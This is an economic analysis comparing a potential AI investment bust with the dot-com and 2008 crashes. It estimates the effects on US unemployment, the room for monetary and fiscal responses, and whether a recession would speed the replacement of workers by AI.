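*Firm Leverage, Consumer Demand, and Unemployment during the Great Recession* (Giroud and Mueller, 2017) found that when consumers cut their spending, counties where firms had borrowed more lost significantly more jobs. A firm with little debt can borrow to get through a bad year, while one with large interest payments may have to dismiss staff. Job losses can therefore be greater when lost household wealth and tight credit occur together.

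### Why the crashes had such different effects

People who lost money on internet shares were mostly well off and had rarely borrowed to buy them. The housing crash also hit families whose home was their only large asset and who still owed most of its price. These families cut their spending more for each dollar lost than the shareholders had, and when they stopped paying their mortgages, the losses passed to lenders.

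Borrowing played a smaller part in the dot-com boom than in the housing boom. Telecoms companies owed a great deal and many defaulted, but their shareholders and bondholders took much of the loss, and the banking system remained sound. Finance added jobs during the 2001 recession. In 2008 the largest lenders had financed mortgages with loans that they had to renew every few days or weeks. When other institutions stopped trusting them, they had to cut lending to businesses unconnected to housing.

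Failing lenders seem to have made a large difference to job losses, which became far more severe after September 2008. But households had been cutting their spending since early that year, so the recession would probably have deepened even without a panic.

Home building also employed many more Americans than internet companies did. Construction had lost 2.2 million jobs by the end of 2010, more than a quarter of its peak employment. Workers build houses on site, mostly from domestic materials, so few of the lost jobs were abroad.

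A technology boom can end in a lending crisis too. In September 1873 Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had lent heavily to a new transcontinental railway, ran out of money and started a panic. The depression that followed lasted more than five years and, as NPR recounts, helped provoke a populist uprising.

### How the AI boom compares

In October 2025, the IMF warned in *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* that an AI bust "could rival the dot-com crash of 2000–01 in severity". Its reasons included a few technology companies' dominance of share indexes, the role of lightly regulated private credit and governments' limited room to respond.

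The table sets out how the three booms compare. The AI column uses figures from 2026.

| | Dot-com boom | Housing boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Shares worth 132% of a year's output in 2001, after prices had begun to fall | Houses, more than shares, were overpriced | Shares worth 226% of output in January; IMF estimate of overvaluation about half that of the dot-com boom |
| Profits of leading firms | Good at large equipment makers, absent at many internet companies | Record bank profits, partly from mortgages | Very high at hyperscalers, which have little spare cash; many AI developers lose money |
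| Growth of investment | IT investment rose by 1.2% of output in 1995–2000 | Home building rose by about 2% of output in 2000–05 | Four hyperscalers' spending rose by about 1.2% of output in one year, some of it abroad |
| Debt | Limited, mostly telecoms | Home mortgages of more than $10 trillion, over 70% of output | Known hyperscaler and circular-deal debt of less than 5% of output |
| Household exposure | Shares 26% of net worth | Homes, often with large mortgages | Shares 31% of net worth |
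| Room for policy | Fed's rate at 6.5%, federal debt about a third of output | Fed's rate at 5.25%, federal debt about a third of output | Fed still raising rates, inflation at 3.8%, federal debt about as large as output |

Valuations look better or worse than in 2000 depending on the measure. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) put overvaluation at only about half the dot-com level, because companies were earning more and share prices had therefore risen less relative to profits than in the 1990s. The S&P 500 rose about 7 percent between the start of 2026 and 4 December, so the estimate may still be roughly right if profits have grown as fast.

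Relative to output, however, the stock market is much larger than it was in 2000. Krugman found that at the end of September 2026 the ratio was still well above its dot-com peak. A smaller percentage fall can therefore destroy almost as much wealth:

loss as a share of output = market value as a share of output × percentage fall in share prices

When shares are worth 132 percent of a year's output, a 49 percent fall wipes out wealth equal to about 65 percent of output. When they are worth 226 percent, a 25 percent fall wipes out nearly as much, about 57 percent of output. Foreigners would bear some of that loss, and American households may now respond less to each dollar lost, but a correction could still do considerable damage even if shares are only half as overvalued as in 2000.

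The hyperscalers are profitable, whereas investors in the dot-com boom often bought companies with hardly any revenue. Krugman doubts that these profits will protect shareholders, because rivals such as Chinese developers of cheap models could take the profits investors expect. He wrote that the hyperscalers may turn out to be "future WorldComs". The comparison seems too harsh for the companies themselves, because WorldCom had hidden its losses through fraud, while Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have large businesses that would survive without AI. It fits neoclouds better, since they have borrowed heavily and have little to sell besides AI computing.

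A reassuring 2025 comparison between AI investment and the dot-com boom is now out of date. In October 2025, the IMF's Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas said that AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4 percent of US output since 2022, compared with 1.2 percent in the dot-com boom (Carrier Management, 2025). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, four hyperscalers spent about $96 billion more than a year earlier, which is about 1.2 percent of US output at an annual rate. Even if only half of that increase was AI investment in the United States, the rise in one year would be about 0.6 percent of output, more than Gourinchas found for the previous three years.

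Other reassurances have weakened too. Mckenzie's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists* reports that in January 2026 Shane Oliver of the Australian investment company AMP listed several differences from the late 1990s, including strong technology profits, lower bond yields and a building boom still in its early days. Profits are still strong, but spending on data centres has used up most of the cash. Ten-year government bonds yielded about 5 percent in early December, much closer to the 6 to 6.5 percent of early 2000. The building boom now takes more than 2 percent of output, so it is no longer in its early days.

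### Which crash an AI bust would resemble

An AI bust would start like the dot-com crash in most respects. Investors have again paid high prices for a new technology before knowing who will profit from it, and companies may again have built more than customers need. Most of the first losses would fall on well-off shareholders, who cut their spending by relatively little for each dollar lost. Unemployment would again start from about 4 percent.

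The AI boom resembles 2008 in how companies pay for data centres. Lenders are again using separate companies and complicated deals that make it hard to see who would bear the losses. Many midsize employers also depend on the same private credit funds. Chodorow-Reich's results suggest that these employers would cut jobs if their lenders got into trouble, while the largest companies could probably borrow elsewhere.

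AI debts are much smaller than American mortgages were, but the 2008 crisis started with losses on subprime mortgages, which came to only about $1.3 trillion in early 2007, or 9 percent of output. Those losses did so much damage because banks had little capital to absorb them and relied on loans that lenders could pull overnight. Most private credit funds are less exposed to sudden withdrawals, so a panic on the scale of 2008 is less likely even if many AI loans go bad.

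Some features of the AI boom have no close parallel in either crash. If the boom collapsed, much of the lost work would be in factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which would protect some American jobs. The US labour force is hardly growing, so a given loss of jobs would raise unemployment less than it did after 2001. But employers can now buy technology that does some office work, which could make them slower to rehire.

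Policymakers have room to act, but they face different limits than before. The Fed cut its rate by 5.5 percentage points after the dot-com boom and by about 5 points after the housing boom. Xinhua reported that two-year government bonds yielded 4.8 percent on 4 December 2026, so investors expected interest rates to stay high enough to allow cuts of a similar size. But inflation could delay those cuts, and the government owes about three times as much relative to output as it did in 2000 or 2007.

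Housing may also do less to soften a downturn than it did in 2001, when home building stayed strong and rising house prices supported spending. This time home building was already shrinking before any crash.

If unemployment rose as much as it did after 2007, it would go from 4 to 9 percent, and about 8.6 million more people would be out of work. Early job figures might not show whether such a rise was coming. In September 2008, employment had fallen no further than in the mild recession of 2001, and the worst six months of job losses were still to come.

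## What scenario models predict and what policy could do

Past crashes are only a rough guide to what a crash would do to today's economy, so economists also run scenarios. These estimate what would happen to output and jobs if, for example, share prices fell by half, but not how likely such a fall is.

Most scenarios come from a model, a set of equations that link spending, prices, interest rates and jobs. Economists run the model once without the shock, to get a baseline, and once with it. The result is the difference between the two runs, so a scenario that takes one percentage point off growth can still describe a growing economy. Citrini's 2028 scenario is a narrative written without a model.

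Surveys give a better idea of how likely a crash is. In a World Economic Forum survey of chief economists published in January 2026, 52 percent expected AI-related US shares to fall over the next year and 40 percent expected further gains, according to Scoop's *Chief Economists Perceive Relative Resilience But Remain Concerned About Asset Prices, Debt*. If prices did fall sharply, 74 percent thought the effects would spread across the world economy. But the 52 percent may include economists who expected only a small fall, and the 74 percent did not have to say how bad the effects would be. Two thirds also expected AI to cause modest job losses within two years, TRENDS MENA reported, but that forecast is about automation and does not depend on a crash.

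Scenario results differ mainly because economists assume different shocks. A 50 percent fall in share prices does more harm than a 20 percent fall, and either does more harm if lenders stop lending. The results also depend on how the central bank responds. Most models assume that it cuts interest rates when output drops, so their results already include the support from those cuts.

### The IMF's AI scenarios

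The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (January 2026) estimated that a moderate correction in AI shares would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points, which would have lowered its forecast for the year from 3.3 to 2.9 percent. The estimate comes from an October 2025 scenario in which AI shares fall as part of a general tightening of financial conditions, and loans become more expensive for all borrowers, including companies with no link to AI. The 0.4 points therefore include more than the effect of falling AI shares, and they don't measure the effect of a collapse. The IMF called the effect on growth "highly uncertain" because it depends on how financial conditions react.

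The IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (April 2026) describes a harsher scenario, in which the AI boom reverses while investors around the world pull out of risky assets. Output falls and trade imbalances shrink, presumably because Americans who have lost money buy fewer foreign goods and companies import fewer servers. Central banks in the model respond to the slump, and government budgets cushion it automatically, since people who earn less pay less tax and more of them claim benefits. If real central banks moved more slowly than in the model, the damage would be greater.

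In the same chapter, the IMF separately put the chance of a US recession in 2026 at 35 percent, up from 30 percent six months earlier. It defined a recession as growth below 1 percent for the year and based the estimate on past shocks, with extra weight on bad years and on the oil crises of the 1970s. The estimate covers recessions from any cause, so it is not the probability of an AI crash. By October the IMF expected the US economy to grow by 2.3 percent in 2026, so a recession by that definition had become very unlikely.

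The IMF's October outlook included a larger AI bust. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes three scenarios:

- AI spreads widely and raises productivity, which brings strong growth with little inflation.
- AI works, but chip makers and other suppliers can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise for a while, and the gains in productivity come later.
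- AI disappoints, or AI companies earn far less than investors expect. US investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices crash and the dollar weakens.

In the last of these, global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say which scenario was most likely. In April it had expected the world economy to grow by about 3.1 percent a year from 2028 to 2031, so the full 1.3-point loss would leave growth of about 1.8 percent. World growth has fallen below 2 percent only in very bad years, such as 2009 and 2020.

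The October figure is three times January's, but the two are not directly comparable because one describes a moderate correction in 2026 and the other a crash whose worst effects come in 2028. A later crash could also do more harm because there would be more investment to lose. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of output a year. The four largest hyperscalers are spending about 2.2 percent of output in 2026. If the same share of spending goes to imports in both cases, halving the larger amount would reduce US output by about 0.75 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for halving the smaller one.

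Neither IMF figure is an estimate of US unemployment. As a rough guide, Okun's law implies that if US growth fell by the same 1.3 points, unemployment would rise by about 0.65 points. US growth would probably fall by more than the world average, since Americans own most of the shares.

### A halved stock market without a recession

*Picture This*, published in December 2025 by the financial data company S&P Global Market Intelligence, describes a scenario in which leading AI shares sell off and drag down the rest of the market, technology companies with too much debt default, and banks cut lending sharply. The S&P 500 loses more than half its value and over 2.5 million American jobs disappear, yet the United States avoids a recession.

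The title places all those jobs in the technology sector, while the text places them "in the tech sector and beyond". The text must be closer to the truth, because the information sector and firms that design computer systems together employ a little over 5 million Americans, and almost half of them would be out of work if the title were right. The same two industries lost about 690,000 jobs after the dot-com crash.

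Losing 2.5 million jobs would be serious but not extreme. It is about 1.6 percent of US employment, compared with 2 percent in the long decline after the dot-com crash and more than 6 percent after 2007. But it is hard to see how the economy could lose that many jobs without a recession. If all those workers became unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by about 1.5 points, and by Okun's law output would be about 3 percent below trend. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2.3 percent a year, output would shrink by about 0.6 percent if the jobs were all lost within one year. If the losses were spread over two years, output would still grow by a little under 1 percent a year.

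So the combination is possible if the losses come slowly. It could also partly reflect how a model measures job losses, because it may compare employment with a baseline in which employment keeps growing. But employers were adding only about 47,000 jobs a month in the autumn of 2026, which would come to 1.1 million over two years. If employment ended up 2.5 million below that baseline, it would still have fallen by about 1.4 million.

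Household spending is a bigger problem. If the market fell 50 percent from its present size, households would cut their spending by $400 billion a year if they spent 1 cent less for each dollar lost, and by $1.2 trillion if they spent 3 cents less. The economy might withstand the smaller cut, but the larger one is 3.6 percent of output, even before the defaults and bank cutbacks that S&P Global also assumes. The job losses it projects look reasonable, perhaps even low, but a crash that large would probably bring a recession unless households barely reacted or policymakers moved very quickly.

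The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test of large banks used a much grimmer scenario with a crash of similar size. Share prices fell by half, house prices fell by a third and unemployment rose to 10 percent. The Fed chose the 10 percent in advance, rather than calculating it from the fall in share prices, to find out whether banks could survive such a deep recession and keep lending. All the banks passed, but the test does not estimate how many jobs would be lost in a crash.

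### From a 30 percent fall to the unemployment rate

The table uses the figures above to work through a low and a high case for a crash over roughly two years. In both cases, US share prices fall by 30 percent and stay down, which destroys about $24 trillion of wealth. Lenders keep lending, and neither the Fed nor Congress responds.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in household spending | $240 billion (1 cent per dollar lost) | $720 billion (3 cents) |
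| Lost investment, after imports | $76 billion (four hyperscalers cut a quarter) | $151 billion (they cut half) |
| First-round loss | $316 billion | $871 billion |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lost output | $316 billion (1.0%) | $1.3 trillion (4.0%) |
| Rise in unemployment by Okun's law | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Unemployment rate, starting from 4.0% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| More people unemployed | about 800,000 | about 3.4 million |

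In the low case there is no recession. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2.3 percent, the IMF's forecast for 2027, it would still grow by about 1.3 percent even if the whole loss came in a single year. In the high case, output would fall by 1.7 percent if the loss came in one year, or barely grow for two years if the loss were spread over both. An unemployment rate of 6 percent would be close to the 6.3 percent peak after the dot-com crash.

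The household response matters most. Changing only that response, from 1 cent to 3, raises the low case from 0.5 to 1.2 points of unemployment. The low case rises to 0.7 points if only the multiplier changes, and to 0.6 if only the investment cut changes. Settling the argument between Furman and Baker would therefore be more useful for judging whether an AI crash would cause a recession than a better forecast of data-centre spending.

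Some of the investment loss may already be in the baseline. The Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) notes that the IMF's forecasts assume the boom in AI demand will moderate. If so, a cut in data-centre spending would take less off the 2.3 percent than the table shows.

A breakdown in credit could matter as much as the household response, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its effect. Chodorow-Reich attributed a third to a half of the job losses at small and medium-sized firms after Lehman's failure to tight credit. If tight credit added job losses to the high case and accounted for the same share of the total, unemployment would rise by 3 to 4 points, to between 7 and 8 percent. This estimate applies his result well beyond the firms he studied, and a panic as bad as 2008 is less likely this time. Even with these added losses,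 unemployment would reach 10 percent only if the crash were larger than 30 percent or something else went wrong at the same time.

### How far interest rates could fall

A Fed rate cut makes loans cheaper for companies and home buyers, usually gives share prices some support, and tends to weaken the dollar, which helps exporters. Most of the effect on jobs takes a year or more to arrive. In January 2026 the IMF advised central banks to cut rates quickly if AI shares fell and demand dropped with them.

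The Fed's rate was between 3.5 and 3.75 percent at the end of 2025, and in April 2026 the IMF expected it to fall to about 3.1 percent by the end of 2027. Instead, the Fed was raising rates by the autumn. Judging by the 4.8 percent yield on two-year government bonds in early December, the Fed has nearly as much room to cut rates as it had in 2007.

Inflation may keep the Fed from using its room to cut interest rates early. War in the Middle East has closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. The IMF assumes that oil will average about $96 a barrel in 2026, 41 percent more than in 2025, and that the strait will reopen in March 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The IMF expects US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to the Fed's 2 percent target only in mid-2028, whereas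 in April it expected this to happen during 2027.

The table compares the position in December 2026 with the two earlier moments when the Fed began to cut.

| | January 2001 | September 2007 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's rate | First cut, from 6.5% | First cut, from 5.25% | Still rising |
| Inflation on the Fed's preferred measure | Between 2 and 3% | Between 2 and 3% | 3.8% in October |
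| Ten-year government bond yield | About 5% | About 4.5% | About 5% |
| Government budget in the latest year | Surplus of about 2% of output | Deficit of about 1% | Deficit of about 7.5%, including states and cities |
| Federal debt held by investors | About a third of output | About a third of output | About as large as output |

High oil prices can delay interest rate cuts in a downturn, as they did in 2008. The Fed had lowered its rate to 2 percent by the end of April, but held it there until October because oil had pushed up inflation. It did not cut even on the day after Lehman failed. Unemployment rose by more than a percentage point during the pause.

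A crash would itself reduce inflation, so the conflict between controlling prices and protecting jobs would ease as the slump deepened. In the low case, though, the Fed might not cut interest rates at all. It has been raising them to slow spending, and a modest fall in share prices would also slow spending somewhat, so at first the Fed could just stop raising rates. In the high case it would have a stronger reason to respond, but it would see share prices fall months before it saw job losses, and would have to decide whether to act in the meantime.

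Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, may be more willing to cut interest rates than one would expect from the inflation figures. He said in October that AI was a positive supply shock in the long run, which could increase what the economy can produce without necessarily raising inflation, 凤凰网 reported. But that view gives less reason to cut rates after a crash caused by AI falling short of expectations. In the same week, Kristalina Georgieva of the IMF urged central banks to keep rates high wherever inflation persisted, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom* (2026).

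Rate cuts may also help households less than they did in 2001, when millions of homeowners refinanced their mortgages and had more to spend each month. Many of today's owners have fixed mortgages from 2020 and 2021 at around 3 percent, and they would gain nothing from refinancing unless mortgage rates fell below that. Rates on new mortgages also follow the ten-year government bond yield more closely than the Fed's rate. In past crashes, investors bought government bonds and pushed that yield down. It also fell slightly during this autumn's sell-off, which is mildly hopeful, but a deep crash would bring much more government borrowing, and investors might be less willing to buy the extra bonds.

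### What emergency lending can fix

A central bank can also lend directly when private lenders are too frightened to. Suppose a fund owns loans that borrowers will eventually repay at 95 cents on the dollar, but in a panic it could sell them for only 70. If the Fed lends it 80 cents against each dollar of loans, the fund doesn't have to sell. It repays the Fed once the panic passes, and its borrowers keep their credit in the meantime.

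A central bank can revive lending just by promising to buy debt. When the Fed announced in March 2020 that it would buy corporate bonds, companies were able to borrow again before it had bought any. A similar promise would help most with damage that starts when solvent lenders become too afraid to lend, such as the cabinet maker's lost loan in the earlier example.

Fed lending can't help if the money has been lost for good. If the fund's loans paid for data centres that nobody wants to rent, and borrowers will repay only 60 cents on the dollar, an 80-cent loan from the Fed would move losses to the public. Congress restricted this kind of lending after 2008. The Fed may not lend to insolvent firms or design a programme to save a single company, and the Treasury secretary must approve each programme. The Fed could therefore support the corporate bond market as a whole, but it could not set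 up a programme to rescue one failing neocloud.

Private credit makes a financial panic harder for the Fed to contain. Banks can routinely borrow from the Fed, and supervisors already know their finances. Private credit funds have no such arrangement, and their loans have no market price, so the Fed would have to value the collateral during the panic. The quickest response might be to lend freely to banks and hope that they take over good borrowers from troubled funds.

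### What unemployment insurance would cover

Unemployment insurance starts paying without any decision by Congress. American states run the programmes, and most pay about half of a worker's previous wage, up to a cap, for as long as 26 weeks. Congress usually extends or raises benefits in deep recessions. Some workers could claim for up to 99 weeks after the 2008 crisis, and in 2020 the federal government added $600 a week for several months.

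The cap on unemployment benefits matters in an AI bust because many well-paid people would lose their jobs. California's cap was $450 a week in 2025, so a programmer there who had earned $180,000 a year would have received about 13 percent of her old pay.

Other unemployed people would get no benefits. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim them, which excludes many of the graduates whom employers have stopped hiring, and freelancers generally can't either. In recent years only between a quarter and a third of unemployed Americans have received benefits, although the share rises when layoffs do.

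Unemployment insurance would also replace very little of the spending lost in a crash. In the high case, about 3.4 million more people are unemployed. If half of them drew $450 a week all year, payments would rise by about $40 billion, less than 5 percent of the $871 billion first-round loss. Most of that loss comes from shareholders who still have their jobs. The benefits could not prevent the recession, but they matter a great deal to the families who receive them, and because those families spend nearly all of the money, they keep some shops and restaurants in business.

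### How much the government could spend

Congress would have to approve larger sums. Early in 2008 it approved tax rebates and other measures worth about $150 billion. A year later it approved roughly $800 billion of tax cuts and spending, which the government paid out over several years.

Suppose the Fed responded to the high case today by cutting its rate by four points, and each point raised output by half a percent within two years, which is a middling assumption. The cuts would make up half of the 4 percent loss of output. If extra public spending has the same multiplier of 1.5, the government would need to spend about $440 billion more a year to make up the rest. In the low case, two points of rate cuts would be enough without extra spending.

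The government starts from a weaker position than in either earlier crash. In April the IMF expected a US deficit of about 7.5 percent of output in 2026, and an extra $440 billion a year would take it to almost 9 percent. The crash would widen the deficit further by wiping out taxes on share gains. On the IMF's measure, which includes state and local debt and debts between parts of the government, public debt was 124 percent of output in 2025 and will reach 142 percent in 2031 if policies don't change.

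The interest on a rescue would be affordable by itself, since borrowing $440 billion at 5 percent costs $22 billion a year. But investors might become nervous and demand higher yields on everything the government borrows. At today's level of federal debt, one extra percentage point would eventually cost around $330 billion a year, as the Treasury replaced maturing bonds. Higher yields would also raise the cost of mortgages and company loans, which would undo part of the stimulus.

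Nobody knows where that point lies. Investors have warned about American debt for decades and kept buying it. But the IMF lists rising government borrowing costs beside AI valuations among the main threats to financial markets, as 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026) reported, and its October outlook includes a separate scenario of trouble in commodity and bond markets. An AI crash that coincided with another jump in oil prices would be the hardest case for policymakers. The world has softened the current oil shock partly by drawing down oil inventories, which the IMF warned in October were approaching levels at which prices could jump.

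State governments could make a recession worse. Almost all of them must balance their budgets, so when tax revenue falls they cut spending or raise taxes during the slump. California is especially exposed because it relies heavily on income tax from people who have made money on shares. After 2008, state and local governments cut more than half a million jobs, many of them in schools, and most of those cuts came after the recession had officially ended. Federal grants to states can prevent such layoffs, and they work quickly because the teachers are already on the payroll.

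## Whether a recession would speed the replacement of workers by AI

Rate cuts and public spending can bring customers back after a crash, but employers don't have to rehire the workers they laid off. Some may have found that AI can do part of the work. There is fairly good evidence that American employers changed how they worked around past recessions, but that evidence concerns computers and factory machines, and economists have struggled to find the same pattern in other countries.

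### Why automation might come in bursts

Installing a new system disrupts a business. Staff have to learn it, managers have to move records and rearrange duties, and the business serves fewer customers in the meantime. The disruption costs less in a slump, because the business has fewer customers to turn away.

Suppose an insurer could buy an AI system for $200,000 that would save $600,000 in wages over its useful life. In a good year, the disruption from switching to the system would cost the insurer $500,000 of business, leaving it $100,000 worse off overall. In a slump, the disruption would cost only $250,000, so the insurer would end up $150,000 better off.

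Employers also put off dismissals while business is good. Gita Gopinath made this point in *Crisis Amplifier?*, a 2024 speech she gave while at the IMF. Profitable firms can afford to buy new technology and still keep the workers it could replace. When profits fall, they let those workers go, and the effects of several years of automation show up in the job figures at once. These firms already have the technology, so they don't have to buy anything new during the recession.

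Rehiring gives employers another chance to reorganise. A firm with ten clerks seldom reconsiders what skills the job requires. If it lays off four in a recession, it can hire two people who can supervise AI software when business recovers and leave the other two posts unfilled.

In *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?* (2018), Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel built the cost of disruption into a model of the whole economy. Firms in the model can switch to a technology that needs more skilled workers, and workers can take time out to learn the skills. Both do this mostly in downturns, when firms lose less output by switching and workers lose less income by training. This deepens the recession but spreads the new technology sooner. The model reproduces the long decline of routine jobs and the main features of the 2008 recession, which suggests the mechanism could be large enough to matter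 but doesn't show that firms really behave this way.

### When routine jobs disappeared

Routine jobs consist largely of tasks that follow set rules, such as filing records or running a machine on an assembly line. The share of Americans who work in these jobs fell between 1990 and 2017, and Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that 88 percent of the decline came during recessions or in the months just before or after, NPR reported. The three recessions in that period lasted a total of 34 months, about a tenth of the time. After each one, employment was slow to recover only in routine occupations.

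The 88 percent figure does not prove that firms automated faster in recessions, because steady automation can produce the same pattern. Suppose an industry starts with 100 jobs and automation removes one every year for ten years. Growing sales add one job in each of the eight good years, and falling sales remove four in each of the two recession years. The industry ends with 90 jobs, and all ten net losses come in the recession years, even though automation removed one job every year.

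If this is what happened, recessions made the effects of automation visible but did not speed it up. Workers would still lose their jobs in large groups, but a recession would not increase the number of jobs that automation removes over a decade.

Some economists object more simply that many routine jobs are in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in almost every recession. American construction workers lost their jobs after 2006 because home sales fell, and many factories were losing customers to foreign competitors. Counting all those job losses as automation would exaggerate its role. But this objection doesn't explain as well why so many routine jobs stopped coming back after recessions, since factories and builders used to rehire when sales recovered.

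Gaggl and Kaufmann (2012) grouped occupations by how employment in them rose and fell over the business cycle. The two resulting groups roughly match routine and other jobs, and employment in both began to follow a different pattern around 1990. They found that without this change, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after the next three recessions, even allowing for shocks to individual occupations. This counts against the idea that those recessions were just unlucky, but it doesn't identify the cause. Computers, foreign competition and weaker unions could all have contributed.

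### Job advertisements after the 2008 crisis

Comparing cities is a better way to tell whether a recession itself changes how firms work. Employers in every American city could buy the same computers in 2010, so steady automation should have affected them all similarly. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, examined whether employers changed more in cities where the 2008 recession destroyed more jobs.

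They used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, collected by a company that searched about 40,000 job boards and company websites. After the recession, advertisements in a hard-hit city were about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for a certain level of education or experience, equivalent to a rise from 31 in every 100 to 36. They were also 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to ask for computer skills or for cognitive skills, such as problem solving.

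Employers can be choosier when many people are looking for work, so some increase in requirements was to be expected. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance estimated that this temporary effect accounted for about a third of the rise. Most of the rise lasted, however. By 2015 most measures of the job market in hard-hit cities were back to normal, but employers there were still asking more of applicants. Much of the lasting difference came from the same firms that had raised their requirements early in the recovery.

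Hershbein and Kahn also found signs that these employers had bought new equipment. Firms in hard-hit cities added more personal computers than firms elsewhere, and this difference appeared only after the recession. Individual firms that invested more were also more likely to raise their requirements.

The effect on jobs depended on the kind of routine work. In hard-hit cities, factory and other manual workers faced a much higher risk of layoff, and their employment stayed low. For clerical, administrative and sales workers, the risk of layoff rose only modestly, and their occupations lost no more jobs than in other cities. Employers wanted more skilled people for these jobs and paid slightly more.

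AI mostly does office work, so the clerical jobs are the closer precedent, and that precedent is fairly reassuring. However, the computers of 2010 could store an insurance claim but not assess it, whereas AI can do some of the skilled work that people kept last time. Employers may therefore have less reason to upgrade a job instead of removing it. Higher requirements would also hurt recent graduates, who already find it harder to get jobs that AI can partly do.

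The study has no advertisements from 2008 or 2009, so it's unclear exactly when employers changed their requirements. Online advertisements also overrepresent growing firms and skilled work, and employers don't always hire the person they advertise for. Even so, the comparison between cities is the best evidence that a recession can speed up a change in how firms work.

### Why the pattern may be American

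If new technology caused slow job recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too, because they also lost many mid-skilled jobs to computers. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) looked for slow job recoveries after 71 recessions across 17 countries and 28 industries between 1970 and 2011.

They compared recoveries before and after 1985, and industries that rely heavily on routine work with those that don't. The table shows how much the growth of hours worked during recoveries changed after 1985. The second pair of rows gives the additional change for an industry whose reliance on routine work is one standard deviation above the average. The 17 countries include the United States.

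| Change after 1985, in percentage points | 17 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average industry, first year of recovery | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Average industry, second year | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Additional change in a highly routine industry, first year | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Additional change in a highly routine industry, second year | +0.2 | −0.7 |

Only the −2.2 and the −2.0 are clearly different from zero, and both are for the United States. In the 17 countries together, output recovered more slowly after 1985, but employment did not lag behind output. Graetz and Michaels found a similar result in industries where robots could do more of the work. The one partial exception was industries with a lot of computing equipment, which added jobs more slowly in the first year.

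Graetz and Michaels concluded that technology was probably not causing slow job recoveries outside the United States. Their American results broadly agreed with Jaimovich and Siu's, though the American data cover only a handful of recessions. The United States may differ because its firms use technology differently or because its rules make it easier to replace workers in a slump. Graetz and Michaels also mention David Berger's theory that weaker unions made it easier for firms to replace workers in recessions, and research by Mitman and Rabinovich, who blamed longer unemployment benefits for slow hiring.

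Comparisons between industries can miss some automation. If a bank replaces clerks with software and hires the same number of advisers, its industry loses no jobs. Graetz and Michaels partly dealt with this by looking separately at workers with a mid-level education, and again found no worsening in recent recoveries. But education is only a rough guide to what people do at work.

Some evidence suggests that firms buy less technology in a slump. Graetz and Michaels found that the use of computing equipment, like that of other equipment, grew more slowly in recessions, and that this had not changed since 1985, even in the United States. Lopez-Garcia (2024), in *Discussion of the paper “Do recessions slow technology growth?”*, drew a similar lesson from research on individual firms. A fall in demand can reduce spending on research and on adopting new technology, even at firms that have no trouble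 raising money, because managers see less reason to invest when they expect fewer customers.

This makes a rush to buy new AI systems during a recession less likely, but it doesn't rule out bursts of automation. A firm can spend less on technology overall and still use its existing technology to replace more people, as Gopinath argued.

Mid-wage jobs did not do especially badly in the first year of recovery after 2008 either. CEPR (2012), the research centre where Dean Baker works, noted that employment in mid-wage occupations grew by 1.2 percent between early 2010 and early 2011, while employment in higher-wage occupations fell by 1.2 percent. These figures cover only one year, though, and many mid-wage jobs are not routine.

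Not every recovery is slow. Firms adopted new technology quickly during the pandemic recession of 2020, yet American employment returned to its earlier level in about two and a half years, compared with more than six after the 2008 crisis. Many employers had closed only temporarily, and the government spent trillions of dollars to support demand.

### Gopinath's 2024 warning

Gopinath applied the argument to AI more than two years before the autumn sell-off of 2026. She thought AI could turn an ordinary downturn into a deep and long one, partly because it can do skilled office work as well as routine jobs. According to the IMF, AI could replace people in about 30 percent of jobs in advanced economies. In the United States that would be nearly 50 million jobs. Gopinath did not forecast how many would disappear in a recession.

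She also described two dangers outside the job market. AI systems that manage investments tend to perform poorly in situations unlike those in their training data. In an unfamiliar crisis, many of them might sell risky assets at the same time, and the falling prices would make selling look right. Companies that rely on AI to forecast sales could similarly misjudge production and inventory, which would cause shortages.

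She overstated the research behind one of her main statistics, that nearly 90 percent of American job losses from automation since the mid-1980s had come in the first year of recessions. Jaimovich and Siu measured the decline of routine jobs from any cause, including foreign competition, and they also counted losses in the months around recessions.

In November 2024 she told an audience in New York that the lack of AI layoffs did not rule out an abrupt shift in a recession "just because you're not seeing it now" (Confino, 2024, *Recession could create an ‘abrupt shift’ in AI adoption*). She is right that steady job figures in a growing economy cannot settle the matter, but those figures would look the same if AI were replacing hardly anyone.

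Gopinath called this a risk, not a prediction. She was also thinking of a recession with another cause, in which AI works well and companies can keep buying it. If a collapse in AI valuations caused the recession, those conditions might not hold.

### How the cause of an AI bust would matter

AI could become cheaper or more expensive after a bust, and the change could matter a lot to the insurer in the earlier example. If the slump also left it with fewer claims to process, the system would save it only $400,000.

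| The insurer's position | Wages saved | Price of system | Business lost to disruption | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump, AI price unchanged | $400,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | −$50,000 |
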